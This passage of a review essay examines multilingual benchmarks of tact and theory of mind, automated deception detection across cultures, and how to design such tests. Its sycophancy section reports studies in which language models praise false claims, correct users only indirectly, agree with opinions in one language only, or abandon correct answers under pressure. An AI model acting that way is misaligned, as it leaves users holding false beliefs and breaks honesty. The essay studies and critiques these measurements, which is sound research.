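| Tamil | 59% | 42% | 0.67 |
| Malayalam | 75% | 41% | 0.62 |
| Deixis | 62% | 43% | 0.73 |
| Speech acts | 75% | 48% | 0.70 |
| Implicature | 69% | 34% | 0.65 |
| Social pragmatics | 79% | 29% | 0.67 |
| Coherence | 71% | 60% | 0.72 |

Gemma did best on multiple choice, with 86%, and Llama did worst, with 51%. When models got these questions wrong, they chose the literal option 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking a wrong answer at random. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.5% when the questions were in the languages' own scripts.

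Singh and colleagues conclude from the lower inference scores that models do better when they have interpretations to choose from. But 57.5% of the inference items have "contradiction" as the correct answer, so a model that always gave that answer would have outscored all five models tested, none of which averaged more than 47%. When "contradiction" was correct, the five models instead labelled the statement as following from the passage 54% of the time. That could come from reading remarks literally, or from a general tendency to agree with the statement.

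Social pragmatics had the highest average on multiple choice and the lowest on inference, so the results don't support calling it either easy or hard for models. The published fractions also imply only about 5 to 14 questions for each combination of language, area and format, so a single answer can move a model's score on that combination by 7 to 20 points.

### Fluent translations with the wrong meaning

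COMET compares a model's translation with the original and with a human translation. To check COMET, one native speaker per language scored 416 translations from 1 to 5 for how well they preserved the speaker's intent. COMET's rankings were similar to the native speakers', with a correlation of 0.86.

COMET still missed some serious errors. In a Malayalam item, a speaker at a station tells the listener not to come to her gate because she will come to them. Qwen translated this as "Come here", and COMET gave the translation 0.78, although the human score was 1 out of 5. A Punjabi item warns against taking advice from Surinder, who is a complete fool. Sarvam translated it as a remark about someone who made a fool of himself by ignoring Surinder, and COMET gave that translation 0.76.

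Singh and colleagues report that such misses are most common for implicature and deixis, but the differences are small, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.81 for these two areas and up to 0.88 for the others. The published examples are ordinary mistranslations of a negation, an idiom or a tense. None shows a polite remark that is translated correctly but that an English reader would take too literally, which is the error that matters most for a test of tact. For example, "Let's see, I'll try" accurately translates the Hindi hedge, but a reader could still expect the woman to come.

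### Nobody else answered the questions

Singh and colleagues didn't have independent speakers answer the items, so VakyArth has no human baseline. The four people who rated the translations didn't take the test either, and the paper doesn't say whether they were the same four who wrote the test. The team review is a weaker check than it seems, because the team had only one designated native speaker for each language. A Punjabi speaker can spot a muddled question in Malayalam if someone translates it, but can't easily tell whether a family in Kerala would agree with the answer.

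Some of the answers are open to dispute. In a Punjabi inference item, an aunt tells the speaker, "You look quite weak." Models must judge the statement that she was mocking the speaker's health. The answer key says "contradiction" because elders say this out of concern. Llama answered that she was mocking. The other four models answered that the statement neither followed from the passage nor contradicted it, though the paper's main text says all five interpreted the remark as mockery. The four models' answer is reasonable, since the item doesn't describe the aunt's tone or usual behaviour, and some aunts do say such things to mock.

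For this reason, items that every model gets wrong are hard to interpret. In an analysis of four of the models, all four missed the same 42% of the social inference items. Singh and colleagues see these as failures of pragmatic reasoning. Some probably are, but a wrong or debatable answer key would produce the same result.

A Chinese benchmark shows that readers can disagree with answers a native speaker has approved. In *You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), models wrote questions about indirect and playful comments on Chinese social media, and native speakers checked them. Human accuracy was 90.8% on a random sample of 300 items, but only 64% on the 343 items whose wording, options or answer the checkers had changed, even though a native speaker had approved every one. Those items were troublesome to begin with, so VakyArth's may well be better. Brglez and Vintar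 recommend testing items on native speakers before using them as a benchmark.

### What local authors can add

The best argument for writing a test natively in each language is that some items can't come from anywhere else. None of the five models interpreted the Tamil mother's invitation correctly. Three read it as telling her guests to go home and eat, and two as telling them to wash their hands. A Punjabi parent's vow to bathe in the Ganges once a daughter is married expresses relief at having fulfilled a major duty, but all five models missed this and read it as a travel plan.

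Tests of knowledge offer some evidence that local material also changes scores. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compared test results with people's preferences between chatbots in Chinese. Scores on CMMLU, a test written in Chinese, correlated at 0.68 with those preferences, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translations of MMLU, a widely used English exam.

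The advantage seems to depend on the subject. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) gave 29 models translated MMLU questions and locally written tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The models ranked in much the same order on the translated questions as on school and professional exams, but the match was much weaker for a test about Swedish people and events. Once the researchers controlled for a model's size and general command of Swedish, its translated scores did not significantly improve predictions of its results on that test. The Swedish test was also the only one without answer options, which may explain part of the difference. By analogy, the story of the moved onion should translate well and the Tamil invitation badly, though neither study tested models on manners.

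### Scores that can't be compared across languages

The main drawback, as with PILAPS's television items, is that each language has different questions. The Tamil author may have written harder ones than the Hindi author. IndQA, OpenAI's test of Indian culture, has the same problem. For that test, 261 experts wrote questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. In *Introducing IndQA* (2025), OpenAI warns against comparing scores between languages for this reason and plans to use them to track its models over time.

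Comparing models within one language is safer because they answer the same questions. Sarvam averaged only 0.36 for its translations from Malayalam, while Gemma averaged 0.79 on the same remarks, so the low score must come mostly from Sarvam rather than from unusually difficult items.

*MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, avoids the problem for facts by having people translate locally written questions into English. Researchers can then compare a model's answers to the same question in both languages. This would work less well for manners. A literal translation of the Tamil invitation would baffle an English reader, and a freer one, such as "Won't you stay and eat?", would give away the answer.

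A single author can also mistake a personal or regional habit for a rule. In one Punjabi item, a visitor is expected to hug a male friend but greet his wife with folded hands and "Sat Sri Akal", a Sikh greeting. Most Punjabi speakers live in Pakistan and are Muslim. The choice is reasonable because VakyArth is about India, but the item doesn't represent all Punjabi speakers. Habits vary within Pakistan too. *Hospitality Speech Acts and Cultural Scripts* (Simral, Majeed and Khan, 2024) examined 45 offers of food and gifts among Punjabi and Urdu speakers there. People were more formal with the opposite sex than with their own, and how they made and accepted offers depended on their relationship.

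### J-PragEval and the items it leaves out

J-PragEval, a Japanese test released in August 2026, at least records disagreement. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, wrote 224 items, 56 for each of four features. The features include honorifics and indirect refusals such as "chotto..." (literally "a little..."), which trails off to avoid saying no. Each item pairs two situations that should get different replies, such as speaking to a client's senior manager or to someone of lower rank. Braun checks whether the model's preferred reply changes with the situation.

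The only model tested, TinySwallow-1.5B, changed its preference on 93% of the honorific items and 43% of the refusal items. Braun attributes the lower figure to the items, because the indirect refusals were longer than the direct ones and the paired situations differed in more than politeness. The published results also contain an error. The model reportedly preferred the correct refusal in 0% of one set of situations and 2% of the other, which is impossible if it switched between two replies in 43% of the pairs. The honorific figures are also inconsistent with each other, so neither result is reliable evidence about the model.

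Each item has an agreement score, and Braun dropped items that scored below 0.6. The average score for each feature is at least 0.97, but the paper doesn't say how many people judged the items, and independent native speakers will review them only in a later version. The cutoff is also lenient. An item that split five judges three to two would stay in, and a model that agreed with the two would be marked wrong.

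Dropping contested items makes sense when people disagree because a sentence is unclear or a detail is missing. But people also disagree because they differ in age, region or ideas of good manners. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) points out that disagreement can reveal interpretations that depend on culture. A test that drops such items makes a community look more uniform than it is. It also never penalises a model for being sure of one reading when local people are divided. An answer key could do this if it recorded the division.

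The loss may be even greater for a test of theory of mind. If everyone agrees that a phrase means no, as in many taarof scenarios, a listener only needs to know the phrase. But when half the listeners hear "I'll try" as a refusal and half hear it as a promise, a listener has to work out what this particular woman wants and what she expects her host to understand.

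## When indirectness is mistaken for flattery or deceit

If a user states something false in Hindi, a language model can say so outright, or it can say that it "would like to correct one small thing". A Hindi speaker may take the softer reply as a courteous correction, or may not realise that the claim was false. Researchers who test models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, have to decide how to score such a reply. Researchers who build lie detectors have a similar problem when a person hedges.

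### Correcting false claims in five languages

*Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) measured how models respond to factual errors in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers turned items from a translated exam into false statements, for example that sunspots increase every hundred years. They put each statement into three kinds of prompt. The first asked directly whether it was true. In the second, a student preparing for an exam repeated it and asked for search terms. In the third, a professor repeated it and asked for academic papers. Neither the student nor the professor asked whether the statement was true, so the model had to raise the error itself.

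The seven models, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to students and professors. Most pushed back more often when asked directly, so they sometimes failed to mention an error they could recognise.

The researchers also labelled the phrases models used. Explicit refutation says a statement is false, while indirect pushback might call it an oversimplification. For four of the seven models, explicit refutation was rarer in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English. When models pushed back in those three languages, most of their replies did so only indirectly. Nearly 30% of all replies to students and professors mixed pushback with praise or agreement, which usually came first.

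The researchers say this fits the usual description of Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba speakers as high-context communicators, but the models' praise fits it less well. Five of the models praised users' statements most in Hindi, although earlier research describes praise as more restrained in South Asia than in the United States. The models may therefore not be following local manners.

The researchers count indirect pushback as "sycophantic phrasing", along with praise and agreement. A courteous Hindi correction therefore counts as sycophantic even if every Hindi reader would understand it as a correction. Training a model to score well on this measure could make it needlessly blunt in Hindi.

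Soft corrections are also harder to label automatically. Gemini 3.5 Flash did the labelling, and two native speakers of each language checked a sample. On indirect pushback in Yoruba, the two speakers agreed with each other at 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but Gemini agreed with them at only 0.56 to 0.58. The human figure may be somewhat inflated, because both speakers had first seen the same labels on an English translation. Even so, a model judge that misses a soft correction will make a reply look more sycophantic than it is.

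### Whether readers notice

The softer replies may suit the language, so that readers recognise them as corrections. Or readers may miss the correction and go on believing something false. To find out, the researchers gave real model replies to 300 people, 100 each who spoke English, German or Chinese as their first language. Each person rated how accurate five false statements were, before and after reading a reply to each. Depending on the group, the replies contained:

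- explicit refutation without praise or agreement
- indirect pushback alone
- praise or agreement followed by indirect pushback
- praise or agreement alone

Only explicit refutation reliably changed the beliefs of English and German speakers in the right direction. After reading indirect pushback, English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate 28.7% of the time, and German speakers 28.6%. Explicit refutation raised these figures to 46.7% and 43.8%, so more than half of the ratings were still wrong. The length of the replies was probably part of the reason. Replies to students and professors averaged about 47 lines, only two or three of which contained pushback, and participants were busy picking out search terms.

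Chinese speakers reliably changed their beliefs only after praise or agreement followed by indirect pushback. This is weak evidence that softer correction suits Chinese readers better. Each group had only about 25 people, so a few unusual replies could have produced the result. The Chinese speakers also saw a different set of statements from the English and German speakers. They were better educated on average, read the instructions in English and could live anywhere.

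The researchers left out Hindi and Yoruba because models' replies in those languages didn't consistently sound natural. This inconsistency makes it harder to defend the softer replies as good local manners. Leaving the languages out also means nobody has tested whether readers understand the softer replies in two of the three languages where the question arises.

### A test for Hindi and Yoruba readers

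A better test would start with corrections written by native speakers, so that clumsy wording couldn't explain the result. Suppose a student says that sunspots increase every hundred years. One reply would say that this is wrong and that the cycle lasts about 11 years. Another would make the same correction the way a considerate teacher would in that language. A third would give only search terms.

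Readers would then answer two questions: does the assistant think the student is right, and is the student right? The Prolific participants in *Pushback in a Haystack* answered only the second, so a reader who understood the correction but didn't believe it looked the same as one who missed it. The two questions together would separate these cases:

| Readers' answers after the soft correction | Likely explanation |
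|---|---|
| The assistant disagrees, and the student is wrong | The correction worked |
| The assistant disagrees, but the student is right | Readers understood the correction but didn't accept it |
| The assistant agrees, and the student is right | Readers missed the correction |

If the soft version did as well as the blunt one in Hindi but not in English, that would be good evidence that the soft version suits Hindi. If it did worse in both languages, politeness would not be a good reason to use it. Some of the students' statements should be true, unlike in the existing study, where all of them were false. Otherwise, a reply that made readers suspicious of everything would seem to work. The researchers should also test both short and long replies, since a reader can overlook even a blunt sentence in a reply of 47 lines.

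### Agreement that appears in one language only

A model can also agree with a claim in one language and not in another. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, March 2026) tested for this in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Spanish and Portuguese. It used 353 opinions from Twitter about abortion, feminism, atheism and climate change. Each prompt said that a friend of the user held one of these opinions and asked whether the model agreed, disagreed or was neutral.

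For 10% of the opinions, Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed in only one of the six languages. The share was 31% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% for GPT-4o mini. That one language was usually Arabic for Claude and GPT, and most often Chinese for Gemini.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the models' answers involve some randomness. Suppose a model agreed at random with one opinion in six in every language. Its chance of agreeing in exactly one language would be:

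6 × (1/6) × (5/6)⁵ ≈ 40%

This is higher than any observed figure, even though the imaginary model treats all six languages alike. The number of times each model agreed in each language is better evidence that language matters.

| Out of 353 opinions | English: agreed | English: disagreed | Arabic: agreed | Arabic: disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 14 | 73 | 96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39 | 219 | 126 | 195 |
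| GPT-4o mini | 63 | 39 | 160 | 0 |

Claude both agreed and disagreed far more often in Arabic, so the main change was that it took a neutral position less often. GPT's results look more like sycophancy, because it agreed with 160 opinions in Arabic and disagreed with none.

Even so, agreement with a friend's opinion isn't clearly flattery, since the user may think the friend is wrong. Aldahlawi and colleagues also report that the opinions that models agreed with only in Arabic were mainly against feminism or abortion. A flattering model would agree with whichever side the user took, so a model that favours one side may instead be repeating views common in its Arabic training text. Testing the same model with users who hold opposite opinions would help distinguish the two explanations.

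GPT-4o judged whether each reply agreed, and its judgments matched people's on all 100 of the English and Arabic replies they checked. Native speakers didn't check the other four languages, where GPT-4o could have mistaken polite disagreement for neutrality or agreement. The three models date from 2024, so their scores may be a poor guide to current models.

### Giving way and not knowing the answer

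A model may also go along with a false claim because it lacks the relevant knowledge in that language. Lack of knowledge could also explain some of the softer corrections in Yoruba, where a model may hedge because it is unsure. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) tried to separate lack of knowledge from giving in to the user.

Researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5.4 mini 200 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages: English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. They then challenged the answers without suggesting a particular alternative, for example by saying that most people disagreed or that it would mean a lot to the user if the model reconsidered. They counted a change from a right answer as true sycophancy, but attributed a change from a wrong answer at least partly to a lack of knowledge.

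Higher accuracy was not consistently linked to more or less sycophancy. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen got 70% right in English but abandoned 64% of those correct answers under pressure. In Japanese it got 60% right and abandoned only 10% of them. But GPT-5.4 mini was the most accurate of the three models and gave way least overall.

The challenge may not be equally strong in every language. "Are you sure?" can be a mild question or a pointed one, and another model translated the challenges, with help from two native speakers. A weak Japanese challenge could partly explain why Qwen tended to keep its answers, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. On a second set of questions, GPT-5.4 mini received the same challenges and changed its answers more often in Japanese than in any other language.

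When the models changed a wrong first answer, they switched to the correct one about 40% to 45% of the time. A test that counted every change as sycophancy would therefore sometimes penalise a model for correcting itself.

Models with similar scores can therefore need different remedies. Llama more often changed wrong answers, so it mainly needed better knowledge. Qwen's problem in English was giving up correct answers. Telling the models to think in English and then reply in the original language reduced true sycophancy by 16 to 34 percentage points. But this could lead a model to apply English manners to a Hindi or Japanese conversation, which multiple-choice questions wouldn't reveal.

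### Looking for lies in written text

Lie detectors can also misread indirect wording. Psychologists have proposed that liars hedge more, make fewer definite statements and avoid words such as "I" to distance themselves from the lie. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) tested whether these clues appear in German and English writing when the facts don't give the lie away.

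In the main version of their experiment, each person chose the statement they believed most strongly from a list, confirmed that they believed it and explained why. They then wrote one argument for it and one for its opposite. For example, someone who believed that camels store fat in their humps also had to argue that camels store water there. The researchers counted the argument against the writer's belief as deceptive, whether or not the belief was correct. They promised participants a bonus for convincing arguments and told them that the texts would appear in a public forum. Including an earlier German version of the experiment, they collected 1,999 German texts and 804 English ones.

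None of the supposed clues was significantly related to deception in either language. Simple classifiers, models trained for the task and general language models such as GPT-4o all performed close to chance. Some of these methods did well on an older collection of opinions about topics such as abortion and euthanasia, but the researchers suspect that the methods had picked up quirks of the collection instead of signs of lying.

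The language models mostly labeled texts as honest. When the researchers asked the smaller models to reason step by step, those models labeled more texts as deceptive, often wrongly, and these errors were often much more common in German than in English. Writers in both languages had done much the same task, so the wording of the prompt alone could make a model more likely to label a German writer's text as deceptive.

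The experiment may understate how much lying shows in language. The writers argued the other side for a bonus and had nothing to lose, which is closer to a school debate than to misleading a police officer. Other evidence suggests that some clues to lying hold across languages. In *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception*, a study of forensic interviews, truthful people gave an average of 67 details of an event and liars about 24. The difference appeared among British speakers and among South Asian speakers in both their first and second languages. But the number of details doesn't measure how politely people speak.

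### What lie detectors have learned from

The evidence on automated deception detectors comes mainly from English. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 289 reports from the past 25 years. Of these, 82% used English datasets, 64% studied fabrication, where someone makes something up, and more than 40% were about fake reviews. Half-truths, omissions and lies mixed into a true account received less attention, though they are probably more common in everyday life.

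Across the studies, detectors were correct about 74% of the time when half the statements were lies. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and only 24% of the detectors were tested on an independent dataset. Switching to an independent dataset lowered expected accuracy by nearly 5 points on average. Large language models did slightly worse than simpler methods.

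In *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension*, Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues (2021) compared eleven datasets from six countries, in English, Dutch, Russian, Spanish and Romanian. They found no single set of clues that worked everywhere and concluded that detectors need to account for culture and subject matter. In the Russian texts, none of the clues they tested separated lies from truth.

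### How a polite hedge could look like evasion

Suppose a deception detector is trained on English statements in which honest ones contain two hedges per 100 words and deceptive ones contain four (these figures are invented). The detector learns to flag anything above three. It is then used on statements from people who consider it rude to sound too certain in front of an official, and whose honest statements contain about four. One of them might write, "I may be mistaken, but perhaps the gentleman left at around nine." The detector would flag most of their honest statements because it would classify deference as evasion.

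None of the studies described here shows polite hedges being mistaken for flattery or deceit, but *Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others* (Taylor, Larner and colleagues, 2017) found a similar problem with pronouns. The researchers asked 320 people in north-west England to write one true and one false account in English. White British and White European writers tended to use fewer words such as "I" when they lied, while Black African and South Asian writers tended to use more. A detector that treated a lack of "I" as suspicious would therefore tend to flag the true accounts from Black African and South Asian writers. Most of the writers were immigrants, which may have affected how they wrote, though the researchers found no systematic differences in the complexity of their English.

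People make related mistakes. In three earlier studies that Papantoniou and colleagues summarise, people detected lies 54% to 59% of the time within their own culture and 49% to 51% across cultures. The drop is small because people were barely better than chance even in the first case. The direction of the mistakes matters more to the person being judged. According to *Cultural differences in the efficacy of unexpected questions, sketching, and timeline methods*, observers tend to think that non-native speakers are lying even when they are telling the truth. *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* adds that misunderstandings between cultures typically, but not always, produce this bias.

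A deception detector can't simply ignore vague speech in cultures known for indirectness, because people there can also use it to deceive. Tabata and Vrij (2023), in *The relationship between Japanese adults’ age and self-reported verbal strategies when lying*, asked 153 Japanese adults how they make their lies convincing. Some said they made ambiguous statements, a strategy that earlier studies in more direct cultures hadn't reported. The same vague sentence can be polite from one person and deceptive from another, and counting hedges won't distinguish the two or show whether a community would consider the sentence a lie.

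### Who could be harmed

People screened by lie detectors have the most to lose from a single mistake. Taylor and colleagues cite reports that police forces around the world use techniques that judge credibility from wording, and Papantoniou and colleagues name border interviews as another setting where cultural differences matter. Even an unbiased detector would flag many honest travellers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 travellers are lying, and a detector correctly classifies 74% of both liars and honest travellers. It would flag about 7 liars and 257 honest travellers. If polite hedging raised the false-alarm rate to 40% for one community, the detector would flag 396 of every 990 honest travellers from that community.

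The evidence that people misjudge non-native speakers is fairly direct. The evidence about automated tools is less direct, because these studies tested them on collected texts and not on travellers or suspects. Such tools could plausibly flag polite people more often in use, but this has not been demonstrated. Loconte and colleagues argue that computer models are still better than unaided human judgment. That is a fair point about average accuracy, but a tool can be more accurate overall and still treat one group worse.

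A study in English and German provides direct evidence that replies can falsely reassure users. People who read replies containing a correction mostly didn't conclude that the original statement was false. The study didn't track what happened to them afterwards, such as in an exam or at a doctor's appointment, so it doesn't show how the misunderstanding affected them. Starting a model's reply with "Wait a minute" often made it push back more, but sometimes also made it challenge true statements.

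The risk is harder to judge in languages that nobody has tested. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) found that six models were generally more sycophantic in languages with little or no training data. For Mistral 7B, the rate was 29 percentage points higher in languages absent from its training data. Gemma 3 12B and Sarvam-M did about as well in some less common languages as in major ones, apparently because their developers had trained them for those languages, but they did much worse in languages without such training. This suggests that a low sycophancy score in English, or even in Hindi, may not carry over to a language that developers overlooked.

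A model that agrees too readily with speakers of those languages may leave them with false beliefs without trying to manipulate them, and Pokharel and Agrawal's results suggest that some of the agreement comes from ignorance. The pattern isn't universal, since in 2025 Aadi Palnitkar and colleagues found that models corrected false assumptions in health questions more often in Hindi than in English. But someone who wanted to exploit an agreeable model, for example to spread a false rumour about a vaccine, might find it easier in a language where nobody had checked whether the model challenges false claims.

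## What building such a test in several languages requires

None of the six benchmarks below could tell a developer why a model understands tactful remarks worse in one language than in another.

| Benchmark | Source of the items | Source of the answer key | Human baseline | Valid comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TactfulToM | Researchers wrote the lies in English, and GPT-4o wrote the dialogue | The researchers' templates | 12 people, on 15 of 100 conversations | Models with each other and with people, in English |
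| TaarofBench | Researchers wrote scenarios from published accounts of taarof, and GPT-4 added variants | Those accounts, with review by five native speakers | 33 people in three groups, on 30 of 450 scenarios | Models with people who know the custom and people who don't |
| XToM | Translation from English, with corrections by native speakers | The English tests | None | The same question in five languages, for models only |
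| Multi-ToM | Machine translation of ToMBench, then new names and settings | ToMBench | None | The same question in seven languages, for models only |
| *PILAPS* | Chinese adaptations of English stories, plus separate television dialogue | The English stories, and the researchers or scripts for television | Ten people per language, on the television items only | Adapted items across two languages, and television items with people |
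| VakyArth | One native speaker per language wrote them from scratch | The same person, with review by the team | None | Models with each other, within one language |

The benchmarks that use the same questions in several languages take their answers from one source, and the one benchmark that uses local questions in every language can't be used to compare languages. Only TaarofBench also tested people from outside the community, which showed how much its scenarios depend on knowing the custom.

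Psychologists have been translating tests for much longer than AI researchers have. The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contains 18 guidelines. Three cover preparation, five cover developing the test, and four cover gathering evidence that it works. The other six cover administration, scoring and documentation. Translation quality, which took most of the XToM team's effort, is only part of development, and most model benchmarks address little beyond it.

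The Polish study of children with and without disabilities went further than most. Smogorzewska and colleagues translated their tests into Polish and back, asked special education teachers to check them, and tried them on 72 children. The children found it tiring to get through all 20 stories in the faux pas test, and those with disabilities struggled to pay attention, so the researchers kept only ten, half of them without a faux pas. The trial also showed that the stories varied widely in difficulty, so they chose a balance of easy and hard ones. They then checked statistically that scores meant the same thing in all three groups of children. But all the children were Polish, so the check can't show that a Polish child and an equally able English child would get the same score.

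### What the test is for, and for whom

A test of theory of mind in conversation can measure reasoning, knowledge of conventions, or both. Researchers who want to measure only reasoning should explain any convention that an item depends on. They can test knowledge of conventions alone with direct questions, such as what a guest in Tehran usually says to a first offer of tea. Most benchmarks of tact need to measure both, because a listener has to know the custom and judge whether it applies. Their designers should report the two scores separately, since an average would hide which ability a model lacks.

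The researcher also has to choose a community, and all speakers of a language are usually too broad a group. Punjabi speakers, for example, live in two countries and have different religions and greetings, so a researcher could sample adults in Indian Punjab instead.

### Collecting situations before writing items

An author who starts from a list of psychological tests will tend to write local versions of the story of Helen and her encyclopedias. It would be better to ask a few dozen people in each community to keep a diary for a week. Each time they heard a remark they didn't take literally, they would note who said it to whom, the words used and what they took them to mean. They would also note when people used the same words sincerely, since that affects how much a listener can learn from the words.

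Test writers can then sort these situations by social function, such as declining an invitation, offering food, answering a compliment or criticising a friend's work, and write separate items for each function in each language. To decline an invitation, a character might invent a reservation in the English item, say "I'll try" in the Hindi one, and use the unfinished "chotto..." in the Japanese one. Having the same number of items per function in every language prevents one language's test from consisting mostly of refusals and another's mostly of jokes.

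The list of functions should draw on all the languages. Malayalam speakers take their leave with "poyittu varam" ("I will go and come back"). The models that Singh and colleagues tested interpreted this as a promise to return immediately. English speakers use "see you later" in much the same way, but an English author might not think to include farewells. If a community has no custom for a function, its authors should leave a gap rather than invent one.

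Fabbri, Mares and colleagues have shown in *MultiNRC* that native speakers can write hard reasoning questions in quantity. The benchmark has 1,055 of them, written in French, Spanish and Chinese. One is a Chinese riddle about why a shallower well is better. The answer is an idiom that means "good times don't last" but sounds in Chinese like "a good well isn't long". Native speakers also wrote English equivalents of the 580 questions on culture and mathematics, keeping the logic rather than the exact words. They wrote none for the other 475, which depend on grammar or wordplay.

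Models scored about 10 percentage points higher on the English equivalents of the mathematics questions, although those questions depended on French, Spanish or Chinese customs. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that models found the cultural facts more easily in English. On the questions about traditions, English made little difference, so asking in a local language doesn't necessarily bring out a model's local knowledge.

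They kept only questions that at least three of five leading models got wrong. This filter works when reviewers can establish the right answer, such as the date of a festival, but it would be risky in a test of manners. Models may "fail" a question about tact because its answer key is odd, so the filter would tend to keep the questions with the worst keys.

### A control for every convention

Each item that depends on an unstated convention needs a control item that states the convention. Suppose Sara visits her aunt in Tehran. The aunt offers tea, and Sara says, "No, thank you." The question is whether the aunt can be fairly sure that Sara doesn't want any. The control item adds a sentence: "In this family, guests turn down the first offer whether or not they want tea, and everyone knows it." The correct answer is no in both versions.

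| Item without the explanation | Control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model knows the custom and can reason from it |
| Wrong | Right | The model can reason but didn't know or apply the custom |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model reasons poorly, or the key is wrong |
| Right | Wrong | The model guessed or learned the answer by rote, or the added sentence is confusing |

One pair of items is weak evidence, but a hundred pairs can separate models that score the same on the unexplained items. Suppose two models each get 45% of those items right, but one gets 85% of the controls right and the other gets 50%. The first model mostly lacks knowledge of the customs, while the second has trouble even when the items explain them.

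The added sentence nearly gives the answer away. A model might also learn to treat any such explanation as a sign that the speaker isn't being literal. A second control can guard against this by saying "In this family, guests say exactly what they want, and everyone knows it," which makes the answer yes. The author can make the task harder by letting only one of two listeners know the custom, as with Leila's aunt and her Danish colleague.

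Translators can also move controls between languages, because each control includes an explanation of the convention it depends on. A Tamil mother's "wet your hands and go" baffles an English reader, but the reader can reason about it once the story explains that hosts say this to invite guests to eat. The unexplained item would still be useful only in Tamil. Controls drawn from all three communities could give Tamil, Hindi and English a shared set of questions about reasoning.

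### Other speakers, and what to do when they disagree

The people who write the items shouldn't decide the correct answers alone. Other speakers of the language should answer every item and explain some of their choices. These speakers should come from different regions and age groups, and most should live in the community, unlike the Chinese speakers at Cambridge who provided the baseline for *PILAPS*. Nobody should see both an item and its control, since the control would explain the item.

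Suppose 60 Hindi speakers read about a woman who answers an invitation with "I'll try". Of these, 33 think she is declining and 27 think she may come. A majority key would mark "declining" as correct and penalise a model that agreed with nearly half the readers. The researchers could instead keep the split, 55% to 45%, as the key and ask the model what share of local people would choose each answer. One simple way to score it is:

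Score = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the model's shares and people's)

A model that estimated 60% and 40% would score 1 − ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.95, while one that estimated 95% and 5% would score 0.60. An answer key that accepted only the majority answer would give both models full marks. With only 60 readers, the true share could easily be 12 points higher or lower than the measured share, so small differences in score mean little.

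This score measures whether a model can estimate how divided people are. To learn how the model would treat a particular guest, researchers would also have to look at its replies. A sensible reply to "I'll try" might be to ask again the day before.

The researchers should also find out why readers disagree before accepting the split. If readers' explanations show that they misunderstood a pronoun, the item needs rewriting. But if 24 of the 30 readers over 50 heard a refusal and only 9 of the 30 readers under 30 did, the overall figure of 55% describes neither group. The item then needs to give the characters' ages, or the answer key needs a separate figure for each group.

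### Why a model shouldn't set the key

It would be cheaper to ask a model how people in each place would answer than to ask them. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested how well this works. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours were in each of 10 situations. There were 150 scenarios in all, rated from −2.5 to 2.5. They then asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average ratings.

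All four made societies look far too similar. On average, the spread of their estimates across societies was only 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. They were also poor at predicting which societies would approve more. The average correlation between their estimates and the survey ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking, which is what a test of tact is about.

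In a smaller test of 16 societies, asking in the local language removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in spread, depending on the model. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered differently even though they had the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced that difference in English or in Arabic. When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were closest, or second closest, to those they gave for the United States.

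On average, 70% of the survey's respondents in each society were students, and the samples weren't nationally representative. But the students' average ratings were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 to predict students' ratings barely improved its predictions. The survey also measured approval, not what people take a speaker to mean. Newer models may do better.

A model could help an author draft items or spot an unclear sentence. Eriksson and colleagues cite an earlier study that found models estimated everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most individual Americans. But if a model set the answers for 20 countries, it would probably make their customs look alike, and models would then score higher for making the same mistake.

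### Checking the judge in each language

Free answers raise a similar problem, because a model usually scores them. The scores from MultiNRC's judge, GPT-4.1, matched people's more than 95% of the time, but it only had to check replies against short, objective answers. An explanation of why somebody praised a dull party is harder to score. Singh and colleagues cite a study by Ishaan Watts and others of 30 models in ten Indian languages, which found that model judges' scores matched people's poorly on culturally nuanced replies.

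A judge that works in English therefore needs a new check in every other language. At least two native speakers should label the same replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Researchers can then compare the judge with the speakers and the speakers with each other. If the speakers mostly agree with each other but not with the judge, as happened with soft corrections in Yoruba, the problem is the judge. If the speakers also disagree with each other, the scoring instructions may be unclear.

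Fifty replies are too few to measure how often a judge agrees with people. If the agreement rate is 94%, estimating it to within 3 points takes about 240 replies. The sample should also contain plenty of bad replies, because when 90% are good, a judge that approves everything will agree with people 90% of the time.

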